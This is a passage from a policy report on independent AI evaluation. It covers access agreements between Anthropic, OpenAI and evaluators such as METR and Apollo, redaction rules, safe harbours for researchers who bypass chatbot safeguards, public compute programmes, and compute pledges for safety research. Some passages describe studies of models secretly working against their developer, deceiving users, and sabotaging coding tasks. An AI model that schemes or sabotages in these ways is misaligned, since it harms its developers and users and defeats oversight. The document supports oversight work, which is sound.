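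METR's staff can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks.

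The most obvious weakness is the team's small size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that reading internal documents will take up most of their time. JPMorgan Chase's trading losses support his point, since about 65 examiners at the bank failed to prevent them. But METR is not trying to audit everything, and six people who can follow a lead anywhere may find more than sixty with restricted access.

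On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI with little human help. So an embedded evaluator has already published uncomfortable findings, within three weeks of the announcement.

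#### OpenAI's four assessors

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give each of the four organisations a different task.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tough tests trigger it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

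METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges this is less than METR had proposed. The two have also tentatively agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI provides computing power and desks but no payment. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

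Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor its training runs. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### The terms beside the pledges

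The table compares the September pledges with Anthropic's agreement with METR and with the published terms of OpenAI's assessors.

| Term | September pledges | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad evaluation from inside the company | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A specific project for each assessor |
| Systems visible | "Employee-like access" | Roughly what risk assessment teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and tests; no internal Slack, the staff messaging system |
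| Staff interviews | Implied by access like an employee's | Staff encouraged to talk | Apollo talks to approved staff and must ask about others |
| Veto | None | None over findings | None over unfavourable findings at Apollo; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Protection for sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information at Apollo; intellectual property and other non-public information at Transluce |
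| Contesting a redaction | Not specified | METR can object publicly | Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions; Transluce can appeal to a board committee |

Apollo is also restricted in publishing what it learns from staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip, but a nervous engineer may say less if her employer may be asked to confirm her story.

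OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. But he argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge, and worries that the company is backing away from it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

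The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which had no reason to understate its own access, says it is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced much broader terms a month earlier. However, the comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because it sets Anthropic's best agreement against everything OpenAI offers. SecureBio cannot publish at all without Anthropic's permission, which is a worse arrangement than Apollo's.

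The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term. If Transluce tested two released models and one internal model, and only the internal one deceived its users, the public report could be accurate and still leave out the most important result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

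### Redactions that readers can trust

Developers have a fair claim to some secrecy, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model sabotaged 3% of its coding tasks after a new kind of training. The developer could reasonably remove the details of the training, but it shouldn't be able to remove the 3% figure or the fact that the sabotage began after a change in training, because readers need both to judge the risk.

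For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This is better than letting companies approve the conclusions, but a company could still withhold the facts that support a damaging conclusion.

Someone outside the company therefore needs to see both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted original. METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to indicate where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Readers still had to trust METR, but no longer had to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the redactions were harmless.

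### Researchers without a contract

Many people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. If a graduate student bypasses a chatbot's safeguards to study them, the company could close her account or sue her unless a safe harbour protects her.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers need both a legal safe harbour, in which the developer agrees not to sue them, and a technical one, in which it agrees not to suspend their accounts. Legal protection alone wouldn't let a student finish an experiment if she lost her account halfway through. Companies can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their queries, so the paper suggests letting trusted bodies such as universities vet researchers, and giving suspended users a proper way to appeal.

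In return, researchers should avoid harming other people, leave private data alone and report serious flaws to the company before publishing them. They should not have to give the company a veto over publication.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have policies that protect good-faith security researchers who follow their reporting rules. The companies designed these policies mainly for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes another customer's messages. They have often handled jailbreaks through separate reward programmes, and Anthropic's 2024 expansion of one was by invitation only. A researcher who wants to study bias or dangerous advice should therefore check that the policy covers her work and keep a copy, since the company can change it.

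A company's promise also can't bind anyone else. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law on computer crime, but this may not cover research into a chatbot's harmful answers. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt such research from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks, partly because the main obstacles seemed to be other things, such as companies' terms of service. A statute could make those terms unenforceable against researchers who follow published rules.

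### Clauses for an access agreement

The clauses below draw on the best terms in the agreements and proposals above and add deadlines. Security conditions would go in a separate schedule.

| Subject | Suggested clause | Warning sign it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The developer may reject a named evaluator only for a security risk or conflict of interest, with written reasons | The toughest critic disappears from the team |
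| Money | Any fee is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the findings; evaluators own no shares in the developer | The evaluator earns more from good news |
| Job moves | Evaluators wait 12 months before working for the developer, and disclose any job or takeover talks | The lead evaluator joins the company after a kind report |
| Scope | The evaluator chooses its questions within the named risks and may add to them | The report answers only questions the developer likes |
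| Access | A schedule lists the models, records and tools; the developer answers further requests in two business days | Requests go unanswered until time runs out |
| Interviews | Evaluators may speak to any relevant employee in private | Managers choose the witnesses or sit in |
| Conclusions | The developer may correct facts but can't veto or rewrite findings | Drafts get milder after each review |
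| Redaction | The developer has ten business days to request redactions, from a closed list of categories | "Confidential" comes to mean "embarrassing" |
| Disputes | An independent reviewer sees both versions and decides within five business days | The developer judges its own redactions |
| Internal models | The evaluator may publish its conclusions when the model is released or after 90 days, whichever comes first | The worst result concerns a model nobody may mention |
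| Urgent danger | The evaluator may immediately warn a named public body | Officials learn of a serious danger from the news |
| Retaliation | The agreement covers the next two major models; the developer can end it early only for a serious breach, and can't punish staff who cooperate | A bad report leads to less access |

Protecting staff matters because evaluators often depend on them to learn where to look. Koch, who helps whistleblowers in the industry, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that recent firings at OpenAI show the risks of letting companies supervise themselves. Employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to speak openly, even in a private interview.

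The deadlines need two exceptions, one for publishing earlier and one for publishing later. If an evaluator finished its report on 1 March 2027, the developer would have until 15 March to request redactions and the reviewer until 22 March to settle any dispute. If the developer released the model on 8 March, customers could wait two weeks for the report, so the evaluator should be free to publish a short summary on the day of release. But if the report described a security hole that the developer hadn't yet fixed, the evaluator should hold back the technical details for up to 90 days and publish the rest on time.

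## Sharing out public computing power

An access agreement usually covers a model that runs on its developer's servers. Researchers who want to study the inside of an open-weight model, or develop a better test before anyone urgently needs it, have to find their own chips, and few universities can afford many. Governments therefore grant researchers time on public supercomputers through allocations, which are fixed amounts of computing time for particular projects.

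Public computing power is usually shared out in GPU-hours. At the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has been running as a pilot since January 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* define the unit by elapsed time, so reserved chips count even if they sit idle. The largest American supercomputers use node-hours instead. A node is one computer within the supercomputer and usually contains several chips: four on Frontier, in Tennessee, and six on Aurora, near Chicago.

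### From application to award

INCITE, the US Energy Department's programme for very large scientific projects, awards up to 60% of the available time on the supercomputers Frontier and Aurora. According to INCITE (2025), another 30% goes to a programme called ALCC, for projects that fit the department's own mission, and the managers of the two computing centres give out the last 10% at their discretion.

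Bykov (2025), in *OLCF User Meeting*, a guide for applicants, describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. INCITE issues a call for proposals each spring, for computing time in the next calendar year.
2. The researcher tests her software on the machine, often with a small discretionary award, to show that it runs efficiently on many nodes at once.
3. She submits a case of up to 15 pages, with a table that gives the computing time needed for each milestone.
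4. Panels of scientists judge the merit of the research, and staff at the computing centres check that the software is ready and suits the machine.
5. A committee of the centres' directors and senior staff chooses the winners.
6. The team uses its time from January to December and can apply for renewal if it is meeting its milestones.

The review in steps 4 and 5 takes about four months. Applications for 2025 closed in mid-June 2024, so the winners waited more than six months to start.

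Reviewers at most programmes want to see how the applicant worked out the number of hours. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives an example of a good request. A team had found that training its model once took about 500 GPU-hours. It planned about 200 training runs across four tasks, split them between two machines, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours of specialised chips on the other.

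The weak request was for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. To justify this, the team cited earlier experiments that had used between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each. It didn't say how many experiments it planned, so reviewers couldn't tell whether it needed the full amount.

#### Taking back unused time

Many teams use their computing time more slowly than they expected. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives figures for Perlmutter, an Energy Department supercomputer in California. On 1 April 2024, 27% of projects were on course to use at least 90% of their original GPU award by the end of the year, and another 7.3% had already done so. About two-thirds were behind. By October, nearly a quarter of projects had used at least 90% of their award, while more than a third were still behind.

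The centres therefore take time from projects that use it slowly and give it to others. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* allows the centre, which runs Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, to remove up to 15% of the unused balance from an INCITE project that has used less than 15% of its award by 1 May. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets stricter rules for ALCC projects. A project with 1 million node-hours that had used 5% of them by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of the remaining 950,000, or 237,500. If it had still used less than a quarter of its allocation by 1 March 2027, it would lose half of what was left.

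Gradual cuts like these are better than the airport slot rule, under which an airline that just misses the threshold can lose its claim to the whole series. Project leaders also get two weeks' warning before an ALCC cut and can ask for an exemption.

But the rules suit steady work better than model testing. An evaluator who is waiting for a new open-weight model may use nothing for five months and then need 100,000 GPU-hours in three weeks. To the computing centre, she looks like someone who has abandoned her project. To support this work, a programme could exempt it from the cuts or keep a small reserve that evaluators can use at short notice.

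AI researchers object more broadly to the whole procedure. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) explains that a competitive proposal has to predict what the researchers will do and find, but the AI projects that need the most computing power are often exploratory. AI researchers also work to conference deadlines, and a long queue just before one can prevent them from submitting a paper. Many therefore prefer their own small cluster, even though graduate students then have to spend time repairing it.

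### Five programmes compared

The table compares the American, British and European programmes most relevant to research on AI. "Unclear" means that a programme's guidance doesn't give a figure.

| Programme | Who may apply | Size of award | Wait | Requests compared with supply | Share for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Researchers and teachers at organisations based in the US | Varies by machine | Up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up; two weeks for small start-up awards | Unclear | No fixed share, but part of one focus area |
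| INCITE | Researchers and companies anywhere in the world | On average 695,900 node-hours on Frontier in 2025 | More than six months from deadline to start | About 2.4 times on Frontier and Aurora, and 6.2 times on an older machine, Polaris | None; 10% for early-career researchers |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers, and companies on some routes | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours on the entry route; more through special calls | Rolling applications on the entry route | Unclear | No fixed share, but UK AISI has priority |
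| EuroHPC AI Factories | Companies and researchers in the EU and associated countries, depending on the route | Up to 5,000, up to 50,000, or more than 50,000 GPU-hours | Targets of two, four or ten working days | Unclear | No fixed share |
| CalCompute | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not open | Not open | Not yet settled |

INCITE's ratios come from Bykov. Dividing the hours applicants requested in 2025 by the hours they finally received gives somewhat lower ratios, from 2.1 on Aurora to 4.6 on Polaris. INCITE's reviewers judged 92% of the 146 proposals to have merit, but the program could support only 81 projects, so it rejected more than 50 proposals with merit.

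For 2025, INCITE renewed the awards of all 36 projects that applied for renewal and accepted 41% of new applicants. This is partly reasonable, because a three-year project is little use if it stops after one year. But a programme that always renews its existing projects can end up with very little computing time for new ones.

#### The American research resource

NAIRR is the programme most clearly meant for AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and other agencies and companies contribute machines, software and credits. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a much lighter procedure than INCITE's. Applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers read it. A committee with members from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and can give them less than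 they requested.

The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the operations centre's tasks, which include building a single website for applications, training users and coordinating the providers. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. The centre should make the machines easier to use, but its listed tasks don't include buying more of them.

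NAIRR's greatest need is probably more machines. Five of the public systems that Dahan and colleagues list have H100s or similar chips, 1,360 in all. NAIRR supported roughly 360 teams and educators a year, so if they had shared those chips equally, each would have had fewer than four, about as many as the typical academic surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues could already use. The comparison leaves out NAIRR's older chips and the companies' contributions, but it also treats the five systems as NAIRR's alone, though they serve other programmes too.

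#### Britain, Europe and California

The UK AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK AISI has priority on these machines, which is probably the strongest support any of the five programmes gives to safety research. However, this priority is for a government tester, and a university group studying the same questions has to apply like everyone else.

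The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, opened three routes for companies through its AI Factories in 2025. Beginners can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours after a quick check, more experienced users can get up to 50,000, and only larger requests go through a full review. Scientists mostly apply through separate routes. The waits are very short compared with those in the American programmes, so a public programme need not spend months on a small request. 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train Pythia-1B, the small language model in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, six times.

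CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, is still a plan. The state's SB 53 set up a group to design it, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law made the group's work depend on money from the state budget. CalCompute's stated purposes include AI that is safe, ethical and fair, so the designers could reserve time for safety research from the start, which would be much easier than taking time away from existing users later.

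### Who gets the time

The best evidence about who benefits comes from ACCESS, an NSF programme that shares out time on university supercomputers, and its predecessor, XSEDE. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) covers usage records from 2014 to 2023. Researchers at R1 universities, the top tier of American research universities, made up 70.8% of users and used 77.3% of the computing time. The average user at an R1 university therefore used about 40% more time than the average user elsewhere.

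R1 universities do most of the country's research and would receive most of the computing time under almost any sensible rule, so these figures don't prove that the programmes are unfair. The records mostly cover ordinary scientific computing, such as molecular simulations. Computing time for AI may be distributed differently, though probably not more equally, since AI work needs costly skills and equipment.

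Computing time is even more concentrated among individuals. In the 16 months to December 2023, the busiest 10% of project leaders accounted for nearly 80% of it. Some of this is unavoidable, because a climate simulation needs far more time than a classroom exercise. But it means a programme can support thousands of people while most of its capacity goes to a few hundred.

Simpler applications seem to help newcomers. ACCESS offers four sizes of award, and only requests for the largest go to a review board, which meets twice a year. In its first year, ACCESS approved more than 93% of 1,167 requests, and a typical project started computing within two weeks of applying. But the review board still awarded most of the computing time, so the smaller awards did more to widen access than to change who used most of that time.

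Shared web services may reach even more people. Some research groups run websites where a scientist can, for example, submit a protein sequence and get back a predicted structure without knowing how to use a supercomputer. White and colleagues found that 35,185 people used services like these over the same 16 months, about three times as many as ran jobs directly, while using only 3% of the computing time. A similar service could let researchers run standard safety tests on open-weight models without each group installing the models.

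Free computing time also doesn't cover salaries, so a small college may win an allocation and have nobody with enough time to use it. Allen and Taufer report that the share of proposals that NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. They also note that the award that funds ACCESS is due to end in 2027, so NSF will soon have to decide whether to keep ACCESS's quick route for small projects.

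### A frontier training run on a public machine

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five times the threshold in SB 53. A GPU like the H100 can perform about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its advertised peak. The run would take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> GPU-seconds, or about 347 million GPU-hours.

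Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s for this work. If they all ran nonstop for a year, they would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours. The training run would therefore occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than seven years.

| Machines | Chips | GPU-hours per year | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five newest NAIRR systems for which chip counts appear above | 1,360 | 12 million | 29 years |
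| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 48 million | 7 years and 3 months |
| JUPITER, in Germany | About 24,000 | 210 million | 20 months |
| The half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet used for research and training | About 870,000 | 7.6 billion | 17 days |

The table overstates what the public machines could do, because it assumes that nothing breaks, that nobody else needs the machine, and that the developer gets everything right the first time. The NAIRR systems are also in different places and couldn't easily train one model together. Even training a model at SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the smallest that the law covers, would occupy Isambard-AI for nearly a year and a half.

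INCITE's machines are larger, but it divides them among many projects. The average award on Frontier in 2025 was about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Frontier's chips are older and have about 40% of the H100's peak speed for training, so the run would use more than 300 average awards, while INCITE made 55 on Frontier that year.

The British government plans to expand its research resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI could finish the run in four to five months, but by then frontier developers will probably be using much more computing power too. A programme that shares time among hundreds of researchers is the wrong way to train a frontier model. A government that wants to train one would need to build something close to a company's own data centre.

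### Dividing a pool that is too small

When projects request three times as much computing power as a programme has, the rule for sharing it out determines which kinds of research can go ahead. In the following invented example, 89 projects ask for a total of 30 million GPU-hours from a programme that has 10 million. The second-to-last column gives the smallest award that would let a project produce something useful.

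| Invented projects | Number | Request for each | Total | Smallest useful award | Reviewers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an open model from scratch | 1 | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million | 1 |
| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | 8 | 1 million | 8 million | 500,000 | 2 to 9 |
| New evaluation methods | 20 | 400,000 | 8 million | 100,000 | 10 to 29 |
| Newcomers' first projects | 50 | 100,000 | 5 million | 30,000 | 30 to 79 |
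| Weak proposals | 10 | 300,000 | 3 million | 100,000 | Below the quality bar |

**Equal cuts** give every project a third of its request. The evaluation projects and the newcomers can manage with that, although their results will be less precise. The training project gets 2 million hours, which is only enough to partly train its model. The interpretability projects get about 333,000 hours each, which is also too little. These nine projects receive nearly half of the pool and can't do much with it, and another 1 million hours go to weak proposals.

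Equal cuts also give applicants a reason to exaggerate. If everyone else tripled their requests, an honest evaluation team that asked for 400,000 hours would receive only about 45,000, less than half of what it needs.

**Ranking** gives the best projects all the computing time they asked for until it runs out. The training project takes 6 million hours, the top four interpretability projects take the other 4 million, and 84 projects get nothing, including all the evaluation work and all the newcomers. Every supported project can finish, but the outcome depends heavily on whether reviewers can tell the fourth-best interpretability project from the fifth. INCITE's experience suggests this is often hard, since nearly all of its proposals have merit.

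**A lottery above a quality bar** removes the ten weak proposals, draws the others in random order and gives each its full request if enough computing time is left. Most projects have about a two in five chance of getting time. The training project has about a one in five chance, because it no longer fits once the projects drawn before it have taken more than 4 million hours. The lottery therefore usually excludes it, even though reviewers liked it best. But newcomers get the same chance as famous laboratories, and reviewers don't have to rank proposals more precisely than they can judge them.

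| Rule | Projects that can finish | Projects killed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 20 evaluation, 50 newcomers, 10 weak | The training run and all 8 interpretability projects |
| Ranking | The training run and 4 interpretability projects | 4 interpretability, 20 evaluation, 50 newcomers, 10 weak |
| Lottery | A random mixture of the 79 good projects | The training run about four times in five, and about three in five of the other good projects |

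Under a better rule, the programme would first ask each applicant for the smallest award that would be useful. In the example, it could give that amount to all 78 good projects other than the training run, which would use 7.5 million hours and leave 2.5 million to enlarge the best ones. It could instead support the training run, the evaluation projects, the newcomers and one interpretability project, which would use exactly 10 million hours. The programme would then know that choosing the training run meant giving up seven interpretability projects and the 2.5 million spare hours.

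Applicants could exaggerate their minimum too, so reviewers would need to check it. INCITE already has a version of this check. Its applicants must link their planned runs to milestones, so if the committee can't grant a full request, it can see which milestones a smaller award would still support.

Programmes can also discourage demand without rejecting anyone. ACCESS gives researchers credits to exchange for time on particular machines, and each machine's operator can change the exchange rate. If the newest chips have a long queue, the operator can require more credits for them, which gives researchers whose work runs well on older chips a reason to move. This is sensible for managing small awards, but it can't provide enough time for a project that needs the newest machine.

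### Reserving time for safety research

None of the four programmes already open guarantees a fixed share of its computing time to outside AI safety researchers. The case for such a guarantee is that a government can influence which kinds of AI research advance fastest by deciding who gets computing power. Companies already have a much stronger commercial reason to pay for research that makes models more capable than for research that might show their products are unsafe. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss allocating computing power to influence research as one of several policy options, although they disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

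An informal preference for safety research can easily fade, as NAIRR's did. NSF described its first call for proposals in 2024 as emphasising "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with other subjects secondary. By January 2026, interpretability, security and trust shared the first of six focus areas with AI for scientific discovery. NAIRR may still support as much safety research as before, but safety researchers now compete with many more applicants whose work also matches a priority.

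INCITE highlighted ten of its projects for 2026, in subjects ranging from fusion to HIV. Several use AI, but none of the ten studies whether AI systems are safe. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, lists 75 projects in total, so some of the other 65 may study this. Still, a programme that judges proposals mainly by their benefit to science could easily overlook work that mainly benefits the public.

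INCITE sets a good precedent for a fixed share. It commits 10% of its computing time to researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 early-career projects won awards for 2026. A 10% share of the hypothetical pool would be 1 million GPU-hours, enough for ten evaluation projects or two interpretability projects at their smallest useful size.

The main objection is that applicants would relabel other work as safety research. A team that wanted to make a model better at following instructions could call this safety research, and sometimes it would be right. The computing centre can't easily tell whether the label is accurate by monitoring its chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying computing workloads as an unsolved technical problem, along with how to provide computing resources.

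A programme could limit relabelling by reserving the time for a few named purposes, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, finding hidden behaviour and checking developers' published claims. Reviewers who work on those subjects should judge the applications. If too few good proposals arrive by a set date, the unused time should return to the general pool so that chips don't stand idle.

Non-profit evaluators would probably gain more from this than universities. Non-profits won two of INCITE's awards for 2025, or 2.5%, compared with 48% for academia. Few may have applied, but an organisation with a dozen staff and no supercomputing experience would struggle to show that its software runs well on hundreds of nodes.

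### What public machines can and can't do

Public machines are well suited to studying open-weight models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Each chip in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips could just hold the model, and 16 would leave some memory free for the work. Using 16 chips for 30 days takes 11,520 GPU-hours, slightly more than the limit for the smallest British awards.

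With that much time, a research group could record the model's activations, look for internal signs of deception, or switch off parts of the model and see what changes. Fine-tuning a model this large takes more memory, but far less computing power than training one. Gil and Jha list analysing, fine-tuning and probing existing models among the kinds of AI research that urgently need large shared resources.

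Research on open-weight models can be useful for understanding frontier models, because the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on UK AISI's cyber tasks. A flaw that researchers find in an open model won't necessarily exist in a closed one, but the method they used to find it may well work on closed models too.

Public machines are also good for developing evaluation methods. Che and colleagues used a small open model in their experiments, which recovered supposedly deleted biological knowledge and are now a strong argument for giving testers fine-tuning access to much larger models. Researchers can also train small models with deliberate flaws and check whether a new test detects the flaws. It is much better to discover that a test doesn't work on a public machine months in advance than during a one-week testing window.

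But there are important things that public computing time can't provide:

- **Access to closed models.** A researcher can pay to query the public product or use company credits, but she can't look inside it.
- **Experiments on frontier training.** Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very large models or during very long training. Researchers can study smaller versions of the problem, but they can't be sure that the results carry over.
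- **A quick response.** A NAIRR applicant may wait three months for an answer, and many testing windows last less than two weeks. An evaluator therefore needs to have an allocation before she knows which model she will test.
- **Secrecy.** NAIRR requires researchers to make their results openly available. That is a good rule for most science, but a bad one for a study that finds a working way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of an open model.
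- **Containment.** Hundreds of people share a public supercomputer, and many need an internet connection to move their data. A test of a model's hacking ability needs a separate, sealed system, which most programmes don't offer as standard.

A public programme could fix the last three problems at modest cost by approving a few evaluators in advance, giving each a standing allocation, letting them withhold dangerous details after an independent check, and setting aside a small isolated cluster for risky tests. Solving the other two requires a developer's cooperation or a far larger budget, so a government that has paid for a public supercomputer still needs rules on access to the companies' models.

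## Obtaining computing power and model use from private companies

Companies already let some researchers use their models free or at a discount. The companies decide how much access to give, to whom and for how long, so critics have proposed requiring them to set aside a fixed share of their computing power for safety research.

### What companies offer now

Most offers are either credits or seats. Credits are prepaid use of a company's API, and a seat is one person's subscription to a product. OpenAI offers credits to researchers and seats to academics. Anthropic gives credits to outside researchers and scientific projects, and it has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups. It also verifies life-science organisations that want specialised access.

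Some evaluators have direct arrangements instead. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens.

Credits and seats generally give researchers the same access that paying customers get, which is black-box use of a released model with its safeguards on. A researcher who plans to bypass the safeguards also needs a safe harbour, because free credits don't change the terms of use.

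#### From award to first use

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens once a researcher has won access. Lavinda started with 15 programmes and saved their public terms on 19 September 2026. Ten qualified for the study because they offered frontier models or computing power for AI, were meant for academic or non-profit researchers, published their terms openly, and were still taking applications or planned to. Anthropic ran four of the ten and OpenAI ran two. The other four were NAIRR and three programmes run by universities or a group of universities.

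Lavinda then had the documents coded twice with the help of AI, each time without access to the other pass's results. She expected to find many hidden requirements that only a researcher's institution could meet, but both passes found just three. The programmes were much vaguer about what happens after the award.

| Finding | Programmes, first pass | Programmes, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
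| Doesn't state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Doesn't state who is liable for how the group uses it | 5 | 7 |
| Shows no clear route from award to intended use without further action by the institution | 8 | 9 |

The last row matters most but is the least reliable. Only five of the ten programmes received the same classification in both passes, and the totals include possible and unclear cases. Only one programme counted as a confirmed obstacle, and only in the first pass. The study is therefore good evidence that the terms are vague, but not that universities usually block researchers who have won access.

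Lavinda also describes her own experience at an unnamed American university. She had won a workspace with 25 seats, but the university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system issued a ticket, but she had no real answer 18 days later and still had none when she published the study. One case can't show how common such delays are, but 18 days is longer than most of the documented testing windows.

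A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had awarded 10,000 seats even if half of the winners were still waiting for permission to use them. Lavinda wants programmes to report how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, and whether the work continues after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Universities could help by naming someone to decide on requests and setting a deadline for an answer.

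These proposals are sensible, and a law on access could go further by starting the award period when the researcher first uses the computing power or model. Otherwise, a researcher who needs three months to get permission loses a quarter of a 12-month award.

### Promises to set aside a share

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The work was to take four years, and a new team called Superalignment would lead it.

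Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI has maintained that it kept the promise, and people still disagree about whether the 20% was meant for this team or for safety work across the company.

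The wording made such a dispute likely. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz. The promise also applied only to computing power secured by July 2023. Suppose a company had 100 units at that point and doubled its total every year:

| Year | Company's total | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
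|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A share of 1% to 2% in the first year would have been too small under either reading. But without a yearly schedule, the company could say it planned to provide most of the computing power later. A binding promise would need to specify the total it applies to, the amount due each quarter, the type of chips and who may use them.

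Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a more ambitious proposal from 2024, in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week in 2026. That estimate measures computing power rather than spending, and a company could spend much of a safety budget on salaries while giving the researchers few chips.

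#### Inside staff or outsiders

A company could fulfil either of these proposals without giving outsiders any computing power. Its own safety staff can study unreleased models and use the company's tools, so they may well use the computing power more productively. But the company chooses their questions, decides what they publish and can disband the team, as OpenAI did. Reserving a share of computing power for outsiders gives the company less control, but they still need access to its models to study more than open-weight ones.

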